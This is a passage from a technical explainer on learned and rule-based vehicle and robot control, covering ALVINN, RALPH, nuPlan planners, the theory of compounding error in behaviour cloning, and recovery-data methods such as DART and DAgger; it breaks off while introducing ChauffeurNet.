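In *MANIAC* (Multiple ALVINN Networks In Autonomous Control), Jochem, Pomerleau and Thorpe (1993) returned to the idea of letting a network combine the others. *A Neural Machine Vision Model for Road Detection in Autonomous Navigation* (Neagoe and Tudoran, 2011) describes the system as containing several ALVINN networks, each trained for one type of road. A further network structure joined them, so the system did not need a trigger line wherever the road type changed.

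Jochem and colleagues also wanted to use different sensors together and to drive on types of road that were missing from the training data. The second aim is more ambitious than choosing the right specialist, because a mixture of networks, each trained on a different road, must steer well on a road that none of them has learned. In his thesis a year earlier, Pomerleau had noted that nobody had shown this kind of benefit on a large problem. MANIAC's networks also did not choose the route, since combining road followers better adds no information about the destination.

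### Highway driving without a trained network

Other groups wrote rules for the steering as well. Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich programmed a van called VaMoRs to follow the lane lines on German motorways. The software searched small windows of the image for sharp changes in brightness at the edges of the lines, fitted a curve to those points and calculated the steering from the curve. According to Pomerleau, VaMoRs processed 13 images a second and drove at up to 60 miles per hour (97 kilometres per hour).

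The Munich group's software had an explicit geometric model of the road, so engineers could program manoeuvres that ALVINN's road-following networks had not learned. Dyna-Vision, a website on the group's work, describes a lane change in 1994 by VaMP, a Mercedes 500 SEL saloon. The car followed a steering sequence planned in advance to move it across a lane about 3.8 metres wide in 8 seconds. Camera feedback corrected for any differences between the real road and the software's model.

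An explicit model is also easier to change. If a road is twice as wide as the last one but otherwise identical, a programmer can change where the software looks for the lines. ALVINN needed a new network for the wider road, and its longest highway run had ended when the road changed width.

However, the Munich approach depended on clear edges. Faded paint, cracked pavement and strong shadows could hide the real edges or add false ones, and a dirt road had no lines. ALVINN could learn to use whatever features each road offered. Pomerleau also reports that, with the same computers, it drove Carnegie Mellon's vehicles four to six times as fast as hand-written vision programs did on the roads they were designed for. That comparison covers only programs tested at his own university, and VaMoRs was already faster than ALVINN's top speed in the thesis.

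Pomerleau later moved to a design with much more hand-written structure. *RALPH* (Pomerleau, 1995) presents the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler as a way to warn drivers who drift off the road, or to steer for them. At the time, single-vehicle crashes in which the vehicle left the road killed nearly 15,000 people a year in the United States.

Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* divides the method into three steps: sampling the image, finding the curvature of the road and finding how far the vehicle is from the centre of the lane. The software then combines the curvature and the distance into a steering command. Pomerleau, in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, a patent filed in 1995, explains how the distance is found:

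1. The software produces an image of the road with the effect of perspective removed.
2. It adds up the brightness values in each column of the image, which gives a single row of numbers.
3. It compares this row with a stored one that represents the vehicle in the centre of a straight lane.
4. It slides the new row sideways until the two match best. The size of the shift gives the vehicle's distance from the centre.

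Adding up the columns strengthens any feature that runs along the lane, so the programmer does not have to specify whether it is a painted line, a tyre track or the edge of the pavement. The method is more flexible than a search for lane lines alone, but it still relies on the road having some pattern parallel to the direction of travel, an assumption that was not built into ALVINN's basic network.

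In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem used RALPH to drive a minivan called Navlab 5 from Pittsburgh to San Diego. RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). It controlled only the steering, while the two researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*

Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015) reports that, for the remaining 50 miles, the researchers had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings and when low sun or shadows confused the software. New paving has very little pattern for the columns to pick up, and a shadow can add a false one. The researchers had expected such problems, and one purpose of the trip was to collect data on more types of road to improve RALPH. Hand-written software therefore also needed varied data, although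 the researchers used the data to revise a program instead of training a network.

### Rules and learned planners since 2023

Many later systems learn more than steering. A planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds and decides how to respond to other traffic. nuPlan, a widely used test of planners, combines recorded city driving with a simulator. It gives each planner a map and the positions of nearby road users, so it doesn't test whether the planner can find those road users in a camera image.

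Dauner and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners on nuPlan with their own rule-based planner. It starts from the lane's centre line and generates several candidate paths with different speeds and sideways positions. It simulates each path a short way into the future and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. The vehicle follows the highest-scoring path.

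This planner beat the learned ones in closed-loop tests, although learned planners better predicted the human driver's recorded path in open-loop tests. Part of its advantage came from the test's design, because the planner scored its candidate paths by criteria similar to those nuPlan used to score the planners. Most of nuPlan is also fairly ordinary driving, for which staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead is usually enough.

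Learned planners have since caught up on this benchmark. *PLUTO* (Cheng et al., 2024) reported a planner trained by imitation that scored higher than the rule-based one, but the version that did so included a rule-based check on the network's output. *CarPlanner* (Zhang et al., 2025) reported that a planner trained by reinforcement learning beat both the rule-based planner and earlier imitation learners. The 2023 result is therefore no longer good evidence that rule-based planners outperform learned ones in ordinary traffic.

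Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, altered nuPlan scenes to include more unusual events. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners they tested could handle these scenes safely. For instance, a planner that follows the centre line has no good option when a crashed car blocks the lane, unless it also has written rules for when to drive around an obstacle.

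At least one production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has both a learned driving system and a conventional one. In January 2026, Nvidia described its software for the car as a learned system that does most of the driving and a conventionally engineered system that runs beside it as a safeguard. As with the 1991 arbitrator, one part of the software can limit or replace the output of another, but the learned part now does much more of the driving.

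The case for a written safety rule is strongest where training data is thin. A rule against driving into solid objects applies to an overturned lorry even if the training data contains none. Engineers can also read the rule, test it separately and change it without retraining the network. Retraining might alter the vehicle's behaviour in other situations.

But a rule works only if its programmers foresaw the kind of situation and the rest of the software supplies correct information. A strict rule against crossing a solid line may leave a car stuck behind a broken-down bus. The rule about solid objects has no effect if the vision network fails to detect a lorry. The 1991 system had the same weakness, because its priority rule could prevent a collision only if the obstacle network's output changed to a sharp turn. If the van had met an obstacle unlike any in that network's training data and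 the output had stayed at "straight ahead", the arbitrator would have ignored the obstacle network and the van would have continued along the road.

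## Why do small errors grow when a learned controller acts on its own?

Written rules can override a learned controller, but for most of a trip nothing protects the controller from policy-induced shift. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) found that this shift can make a controller trained by behaviour cloning perform worse than the expert it imitates, by an amount that can grow with the square of the length of the task. Researchers call this growth compounding error.

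### The quadratic bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result with these symbols:

- T is the number of decisions in the task.
- ε is the probability that the controller's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert meets during the T steps.
- J(π) is the expected total cost when the controller π acts for T steps, and J(π*) is the expected total cost for the expert. Each step costs between 0 and 1.

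For a lane-keeping car, a step might cost 1 if the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise. J is then the average number of steps spent out of the lane. The bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

It assumes that the car and the road respond to each action in the same way during use as they did during the recordings, and that trips begin in the same range of situations. It also counts any action that differs from the expert's as an error, however small the difference. The argument has four steps:

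1. Until its first error, the controller takes the same actions as the expert, so it meets the same situations.
2. In those situations, the error probabilities over T steps add up to Tε. The chance of at least one error is therefore at most Tε.
3. After an error, the controller may be in a situation the expert never meets, and ε gives no information about its behaviour there. At worst, every step of the task costs 1, which makes a total of T.
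4. An event with a probability of at most Tε and a cost of at most T adds no more than T²ε on average.

Ross and colleagues also prove a smaller bound for tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from comparing a series of trips. The expert makes every decision on the first trip, and on each later trip the controller drives for one step longer before handing over to the expert. Consecutive trips differ only in who makes one decision. The controller gets that decision wrong with an average probability of ε, and a wrong decision adds at most u. After T changes the controller makes every decision, so the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, u is a small number that does not depend on T, but if a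 mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

However, ε in this smaller bound is the error rate in the situations the controller itself reaches, while in the quadratic bound it is the error rate in the expert's situations. A careful driver can easily steer back from the edge line, so u is small for lane keeping. But a network trained only on centred images may err on nearly every image taken from the edge. The driver's ability to recover helps only if the network has learned it too, and the next section covers ways to teach it.

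### A worked example

Suppose a network makes 1,000 decisions, which takes about 33 seconds at thirty decisions a second, and errs with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step in the expert's situations. If it never recovers from an error, step t is bad whenever an error has occurred at or before step t. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9999ᵗ, which rises from 0.01% at the first step to 4.9% at step 500 and 9.5% at step 1,000. The average number of bad steps is the sum of these probabilities:

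Σ (1 − 0.9999ᵗ) for t = 1 to 1,000
= 1,000 − 0.9999 × (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰)/0.0001
≈ 48.4

If the network instead corrects every error at the next step, only the errors themselves are bad, and the average is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. With the same error rate, longer trips widen the gap:

| Decisions (T) | Bad steps, no recovery | Bad steps, corrected at the next step | Quadratic bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
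| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 1 | 10,000 |

Real controllers usually fall between these two cases. If the controller took 20 steps to correct each error, the 1,000-step trip would have about 2 bad steps on average.

Trips also vary widely around the average of 48.4 bad steps. About 90% contain no error, and the rest average about 509 bad steps each. An engineer who watched ten trips would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

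The quadratic bound is a worst case, but some tasks reach it. Ross and colleagues cite one with an extra cost of exactly T²ε when the expert's own cost is zero. As a hypothetical example, a controller could have a 10% chance of a permanent error at the first of 1,000 steps and make no errors otherwise. Its average error rate is still 1 in 10,000, but it loses 100 steps on average because an error at the first step spoils the whole trip. In the table, errors are equally likely at every step, so an error on the 1,000-step trip spoils only about half the trip on average.

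Small errors are easier to correct in most driving. A car that is two centimetres off its usual line still sees a familiar view of the road, so the network will probably steer it back. The bound doesn't account for this recovery because it puts no limit on how badly the controller behaves after its first error.

### When does the length of the task stop mattering?

For more than a decade, researchers often took the quadratic bound as a reason to avoid plain behaviour cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the penalty for length comes from earlier researchers' analysis and choice of loss.

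They studied controllers that give a probability for each possible action and are trained with the logarithmic loss. For each recorded step, this loss is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the controller gave to the expert's action. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9, so training strongly discourages a controller from giving the expert's action a very low probability.

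For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here J is the total reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward possible in one run, n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of controllers that training could produce, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the task.

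Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1, and the controller's success rate is at most 0.85 percentage points below the expert's, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T, and the possible loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

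In their quadratic argument, Ross and Bagnell multiply the error rate per step by T, the number of steps in a run, to limit the chance of any error during the run. Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly. The controller and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces this chance at a rate that depends on the number of demonstrations, not on their length.

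The result requires a network that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and a controller that uses the same parameters at every step, as almost all practical networks do. With a separate function for each step, there is far more to learn, so log |Π| grows with T, and the quadratic growth returns when every step earns a reward. If the expert acts partly at random, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with T² when every step earns a reward.

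Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training controllers on runs of different lengths. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, they scaled the rewards to make long and short runs comparable and found that the shortfall from the expert did not depend on the length of the run. In the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs gave slightly better results. The experts in these tests were controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which act more consistently than people. The researchers accept that behaviour cloning is probably unstable in some real applications, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

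### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A controller can match an expert Atari player exactly because the game has a short list of actions, but a steering angle can take any value within a range. If the driver steers 3.2 degrees and the network steers 3.1999, the quadratic bound counts this as a complete error. Nearly every step then counts as an error, so ε is close to 1 and T²ε is far larger than the worst possible cost.

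Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example of this problem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A learner must estimate a smooth function from n exact samples. Its average error can fall to about 1/n, but the probability that its answer is exactly right remains zero. For continuous actions, a useful theory therefore has to start from the distance between the controller's action and the expert's, and describe how the machine's motion enlarges or shrinks that distance over time.

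One might expect that a stable machine would be safe. A system is stable in their sense if the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially, as when a pendulum hanging in thick oil returns to rest after a push. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that even when the machine is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, the error of a cloned controller can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In their main result, the error during use is at least proportional to

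1.05ᵀ × (error on the expert's data)

until it reaches a fixed cap. The growth factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Suppose the error on the expert's data falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. To cancel the growth from 100 additional steps, a team would need about 130 times as many demonstrations.

Their proof uses two machines that look the same in the demonstrations. With one choice of numbers, the state consists of two quantities, x and y, and the controller's action u affects x as follows:

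Machine A: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u
Machine B: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u

Both machines return to rest if the controller does nothing. Machine A does so because x also changes y, which then pushes x back towards zero. Suppose that x is zero in the demonstrations near rest. The expert uses u = −0.75y there, which cancels the effect of y and keeps x at zero. A controller that copies this also removes the effect that made machine A stable, so it must correct any error in x itself. If it adds a correction ax to its action, the next x is (1.5 + a)x in machine A and (−0.875 + a)x in machine B.

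The expert for machine A removes the error in one step with a = −1.5, and the expert for machine B does so with a = 0.875. But each value would more than double the error at every step in the other machine, and the demonstrations don't show which machine the controller is operating. With the best compromise, a = −0.3125, an error in x grows by about 19% per step in either machine and reaches 31 times its original size after 20 steps. The small initial error in x comes from another region of the state space, included in the full proof, where the controller can learn the expert's action only approximately.

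The result applies to controllers whose average action changes smoothly with the current state, whatever the training method. Some unusual controllers can avoid this error growth, such as one that remembers the effect of its last action and could use it to identify the machine it is operating. But if the machine is unstable without the expert, no controller that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case, where errors grow by a factor of 2ᵀ, again up to a cap.

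Simchowitz and colleagues also found that under plain behaviour cloning, errors compound only to a limited extent instead of growing exponentially if the expert's demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path in every direction. This holds even for a machine that is unstable without the expert, provided the expert keeps it stable and the training error is small enough. In the example with machines A and B, a few demonstrations that started with x away from zero would have shown the right correction. Pomerleau's altered copies of camera images gave ALVINN similar information about how to correct when off-centre.

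In simulations of the difficult stable system, ordinary behaviour cloning performed worse than random actions. As training continued, its error when controlling the system rose even though its error on held-out expert data fell, so an engineer who relied on open-loop testing would have chosen one of the worst versions.

### Reconciling the results

The three theories reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the loss, the expert and the dynamics (how the state changes after each action).

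| Result | Measure of error | Expert and controller | Dynamics | Growth of the error with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Any difference in action | Few restrictions | Any | Up to T² |
| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic loss | Consistent expert among the candidates; shared parameters | Any | None if the total reward is fixed; up to T if every step earns a reward |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable case | Distance between actions | Smooth, consistent expert; smooth controller without memory | Stable but unknown to the learner | Exponential in the worst case, up to a cap |
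| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable case | Distance between actions | Smooth, consistent expert; any controller | Stable only under the expert | Exponential in the worst case, up to a cap |

Foster and colleagues need no assumption about the dynamics because their conditions make disagreements with the expert rare, and their analysis already allows for the possibility that any disagreement could be disastrous. When the expert is consistent and actions are continuous, however, a controller cannot avoid small disagreements at almost every step, and the dynamics determine whether they fade or grow.

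Dividing the steering range into a fixed list of angles would make exact matches possible. But rounding the driver's angle to the nearest listed angle leaves a small error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can grow exponentially too.

Exponential growth is also a worst case. Walker2d has continuous actions, yet the controllers in that experiment did no worse on longer runs. The theory shows that errors can grow exponentially even when a controller has low error on the expert's data, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real robots.

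### Predicting several actions at once

Many recent robot controllers use action chunking, which means that they predict a short sequence of actions from one set of sensor readings and carry out several of them before using new readings. Engineers have usually said that this works because it encourages planning, allows time for slow computation or copes with information missing from the camera images. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that it also prevents errors from growing exponentially, even when the controller has complete information and the expert always acts the same way in a given situation.

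In the example with machines A and B, the controller caused trouble by reacting wrongly to its own small error at every step. While it carries out a chunk of actions, it does not react to the error, so a stable machine has time to damp it. Suppose x is off by 1 and the controller carries out 20 fixed actions that would have been right without the error. In machine A, the error in x first grows to about 1.7, then shrinks to 0.4 after 12 steps and 0.07 after 20. In machine B, it also shrinks to about 0.07 after 20 steps, whereas the controller that reacted at every step had increased it to 31. The planned actions will contain some errors too, but in a stable machine their effects also fade.

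A chunk must also be long enough. On machine A, a chunk of two or three actions would end when the error was near its largest. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for sufficiently long chunks in systems that are stable without feedback from the learned controller.

Both groups found the predicted benefit in simulation. On a stable artificial system, Zhang and colleagues found that frequent feedback made errors grow exponentially and that chunking reduced this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues tested chunks of four and eight actions with a diffusion policy, a controller that produces actions by gradually removing random noise. The diffusion policy had less compounding error than ordinary behaviour cloning even with single actions, and chunking reduced the error further. Simchowitz and colleagues used the system from their own proof, which they had designed to be difficult,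 so the size of the benefit may not carry over to ordinary robot tasks.

Stability is a reasonable assumption for many robot arms. The learned controller often outputs target positions for the hand, and a fast conventional controller moves the joints towards them. If something knocks the arm slightly, the conventional controller brings it back to the target without a new decision from the network. A chunk of steering angles doesn't correct errors this way, so a car that points slightly away from its lane will keep drifting sideways if the planned angles are all "straight ahead". A chunk of target positions on the road, followed by a conventional controller, would be safer. For systems that are not stable in this way, Zhang and colleagues propose adding noise to the expert's actions while recording the training data, which belongs with the recovery methods in the next section.

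Chunking also delays the controller's reaction to anything unexpected. If a robot carries out ten actions a second in chunks of eight, a new image can take up to 0.8 seconds, plus computation time, to affect its movements. If a cup starts to slip just after a chunk begins, the hand continues with the old plan. A car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 16 metres during the same 0.8-second delay. Longer chunks give a stable machine more time to damp errors, but they lengthen this delay in proportion.

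Gao and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the problem. The robot can compute its next actions while it carries out the current ones, but it then needs a way to decide when new observations justify replacing the old plan. It can also combine slow planning with fast corrections based on contact, as long as the two remain consistent. For example, a grip controller could tighten the fingers when it senses slipping, without waiting for the next chunk.

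### A fixed environment

All of these results assume that the environment works the same way during use as in the demonstrations. The next state may depend partly on chance, as in the theory of Foster and colleagues, but the probabilities must stay the same. If ε is zero, the quadratic bound gives zero extra cost, because a perfect copy of the expert performs exactly as well as the expert.

That conclusion fails if the machine changes, as when a garage refits the camera in a new position, because the value of ε from the old recordings then gives no limit on the damage. Gahlawat and colleagues therefore calculate two separate limits, one for errors in copying the expert and one for disturbances and errors in the model of the machine. They train the learned controller to avoid the copying errors that would grow most, and add an adaptive controller underneath to counteract disturbances and keep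 the machine close to its modelled behaviour.

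## How can a controller learn to recover from mistakes its teacher never makes?

Recordings of careful driving contain few examples of recovering from errors. Engineers can obtain the missing examples by altering recorded images, disturbing the expert during the recording, asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, or inventing mistakes and penalising them.

### Side cameras and shifted views

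In 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA revived the idea behind ALVINN's shifted images, with far more data and a larger network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a car that steered using one forward-facing camera. The car that collected the training data had three cameras behind its windscreen. The left-hand camera records roughly what the central one would if the car were further to the left, so its images become recovery examples once software corrects the steering command.

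Software simulated the views from positions between the cameras, and all changes of heading, by warping the image from the nearest camera. It labeled each altered image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and heading in two seconds. The software picked the size of each alteration at random, with a spread twice as large as the team had measured in human drivers. Bigger alterations would have covered worse errors, but they distorted the images more. Like Pomerleau, the team assumed flat ground, so cars, poles and trees came out misshapen.

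By late March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. They kept only the parts in which the driver stayed in a lane, and sampled these at ten frames a second because frames closer together are nearly identical. They also increased the share of frames showing bends. The network had about 250,000 parameters, some sixty times as many as ALVINN.

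The first tests were closed-loop, in a simulator that used recordings of about 100 miles (160 kilometres) of driving. After each steering command, the simulator calculated where the car would now be and warped the next recorded frame to match. If the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and scored "autonomy" as

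autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%

Under the simulator's formula, ten interventions in ten minutes give a score of 90%. On the road, the team measured the share of time in which the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. This was about 98% on a typical local drive, and the car also drove 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a New Jersey highway, without an intervention. Under the simulator's formula, even a score of 98% means 12 interventions an hour, or one every five minutes.

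NVIDIA later adopted distance between failures, which is easier to interpret. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that early versions averaged about 10 kilometres between failures on the Parkway, while the best version in 2020 averaged about 500 kilometres on highways, not counting places where roads split or merge. The training data, network and image processing had all changed by then, so better recovery examples can explain only part of the gain.

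The team found more direct evidence when they tested a small wheeled robot called the Husky on a bicycle path, before they had a car that a computer could steer. They had trained its network on views shifted sideways but not rotated, and the robot followed the path for a few tens of metres before drifting off. They suspected that the network could correct the robot's position but not its heading. When they added rotated views with matching steering commands to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

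### A network that steered by the distortions

In mid-2019, the PilotNet networks kept improving in the simulator but became less stable on the road. The first clue came from test recordings that accidentally included lane changes. In simulations using these recordings, networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly.

The simulator and the training software warped images in the same way. Because the training target at the time was the human driver's path, an undistorted image always meant that the car was on target, and any distortion indicated which way to steer and how far. The networks learned to reduce the distortion, so in simulation they followed the human driver's path, even into another lane. A real camera produces no such distortion. ALVINN had similarly learned to steer by smears at the edge of its altered images, but NVIDIA's simulator contained the same false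 cue as the training data, so networks that relied on the cue did well in simulation.

To measure the problem, the team recorded one stretch of highway twice, with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and then close to the right. In simulation, a network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane on both recordings. The score was

½ × |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%

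where y_L and y_R are the car's average distances from the lane centre on the two recordings, ȳ is the average of those two numbers, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. Left counts as positive. Suppose the driver kept 40 centimetres to the left and then 40 to the right, and the simulated car averaged 30 to the left and then 10 to the right. ȳ is 10 centimetres, each fraction is 20/40, and the score is 50%. Subtracting ȳ removes any constant tendency to one side, which is a different fault.

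Many networks scored above 50%. The team then changed the training target to the centre of the lane, which people had marked on the recordings. Human drivers typically wander about 20 centimetres around the centre, so the distortion no longer matched the required correction. Scores fell below 5%, and Bojarski and colleagues say these networks performed excellently on the road.

Altered views are easy and safe to produce, since nobody has to make a mistake. But they cover only errors that a change of viewpoint can represent. If a robot hand knocks a cup sideways, the cup has moved, and warping an earlier image of the upright cup won't show it tilted.

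### Disturbing the demonstrator

Robot arms therefore need recordings of real errors. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) produces small errors on purpose. A person operates the robot remotely, and software adds random noise to each command before the robot carries it out. The robot strays a little and the person corrects it. The training data contains the person's commands without the noise, so the network learns the corrections and not the disturbances.

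The noise should resemble the errors of the finished controller, which does not exist while the recording is going on. DART uses a provisional controller instead:

1. A person gives some demonstrations, and the software trains a provisional controller on them.
2. The software compares this controller's actions with the person's in the recorded situations.
3. It sets the noise to match the differences, usually enlarged because the controller will probably do worse in situations of its own making.
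4. The person gives more demonstrations with this noise, and the software trains a new controller on everything.

For noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the second step calculates

Σ = average of (û − u*)(û − u*)ᵀ

Here û is the provisional controller's action and u* is the person's, each a list of numbers such as one speed per joint. Σ is a square table that records how large the errors are in each direction and which errors tend to occur together. If the controller is accurate vertically but not horizontally, the robot receives mostly horizontal disturbances. Laskey and colleagues found that equal noise in every direction worked poorly on simulated walking and running tasks.

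Four people also trained a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries in a cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method, so every controller learned from 40. A trial counted as a success when the robot had found the bottle and cleared a path to it, and conventional software planned the final grasp. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of trials. DART succeeded in 79% when the variance of the noise was three times the measured value and in 72% when it was six times that value. The lower rate may be because the stronger noise made the robot hard to operate, but with only four people, the difference could easily be chance. DART's lead over behaviour cloning is more convincing.

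In the blog article *DART*, Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) add an experiment in which a robot pulled a sheet over a bed. With unfamiliar objects on the bed, the DART controller covered 97% of it and the behaviour-cloning controller covered 63%. They attribute the difference partly to the component that decides whether to try again or move to the other side. Ordinary demonstrations rarely included a failed pull, so a component trained on them never learned to recognise one.

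DART has no advantage if a controller can already copy the expert perfectly, and its supporting theory assumes that the noise does not impair the expert. Having people demonstrate recovery from a wide range of disturbances is also very costly, as Yoon and Seo (2026) point out in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, but in the mustard experiment DART used no more demonstrations than behaviour cloning. Safety is the greater obstacle for cars, because random steering commands in traffic would be about as dangerous as the deliberate swerves that Pomerleau rejected.

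### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Noise only approximates the learner's errors. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the situations that those errors actually lead to:

1. The expert performs the task, and the software trains a first controller on the recording.
2. The controller performs the task, and the software stores every situation it reaches.
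3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
4. The software adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new controller on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the controller that performs best on separate test runs.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions in step 2. Otherwise a poor controller may fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

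The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to the task length T. After that many rounds, at least one of the controllers meets the smaller bound from the previous section, where the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². The guarantee is useful only if a single controller can imitate the expert well across all the collected situations.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. The controller was just a weighted sum of the pixel values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. A person supplied the correct joystick positions. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

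In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from its training data. DAgger's controllers reached that position too, but the expert then labelled it with the action it would take, and later versions learned to get free. The simplest form of DAgger covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert chose some of the actions during training and its share was halved each round.

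### Why people find this hard

A planning program can label thousands of situations without its labels getting worse. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg describe how a person does the labeling. After the robot makes its attempt, the person goes through the recorded images and moves a marker on each to indicate what the robot should have done. People normally control a machine by watching the effect of each movement and adjusting the next one, but here they have to imagine the effect.

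The group had used DAgger with 160 demonstrations to train a robot that pushed objects aside to reach a target, and the robot succeeded 90% of the time. Most other people who tried to train it found the labelling very difficult. In a study with ten participants on a related task, behaviour cloning produced better robots than DAgger. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) attributes the problem to mislabelling. It also suggests that DAgger's advantage is clearest for simple models, such as the one that steered the kart. Deep networks with enough data may do as well when trained on ordinary demonstrations.

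DAgger also requires a half-trained controller to operate the machine, which could cause damage or injury with a real robot or car. In a simulated task with a walking humanoid, the controllers that collected DAgger's data earned over 80% less reward than the expert, while DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. The two methods produced final controllers that were about equally good. DART also needed only a third of the computing time on this task, because DAgger retrained its controller after every demonstration.

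### Taking over the controls

A person can avoid the labelling problem by taking control when the learner goes wrong. They then drive or operate the robot as usual and can see the effects of their corrections. Taking control also limits the danger. In a version by Zhang and Cho, a classifier predicts when the learner is about to err and hands control to the expert. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the human expert decides when to step in, and the software records the expert's actions until control returns to the learner.

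This leaves the data without corrections from just before each takeover. If a supervisor takes the wheel only when the car touches the lane marking, the network gets examples of steering back from the marking, but none from the previous two seconds, when a slight correction would have been enough. Taking over earlier would supply those examples, but the supervisor would no longer see whether the learner could have recovered unaided.

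A correction also doesn't identify what went wrong. Gao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. A person can rescue the attempt in all three cases, but if slow computation caused the delay, training on the rescue won't make the computer faster.

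Recent robot work combines human takeovers with the robot's own attempts. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a vision-language-action model (a robot controller built on a pretrained image-and-text model). It learned from demonstrations, from human corrections during its runs and from the outcomes of those runs. A second learned function estimated whether each action had brought the task closer to success, so the controller could favour the better actions from its own imperfect attempts. The company reported that this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. These results are for the whole method, so they do not measure how much the human corrections contributed.

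Yoon and Seo try to do without the person. They add cheap recordings from novices and partly trained controllers, which cover many more situations than expert recordings do. A second network, the discriminator, estimates how closely each recorded action resembles expert behaviour, and training gives more weight to actions that score well. When the robot detects a distribution shift during use, it scores its own recent actions and trains on them in the same way. Yoon and Seo report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots with added noise. But the discriminator also learned from recorded data, so in a very unfamiliar situation its scores may be no more reliable than the controller's actions.

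### Inventing mistakes and penalising them

Nobody can safely demonstrate recovery from a collision course in a car, and few would let a learning controller cause one. Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, created such cases on a computer in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). The paper began with recordings equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving, but behaviour cloning on this data was not enough. The controller would hit a car parked on a narrow street, or stop behind it when there was room to pass.

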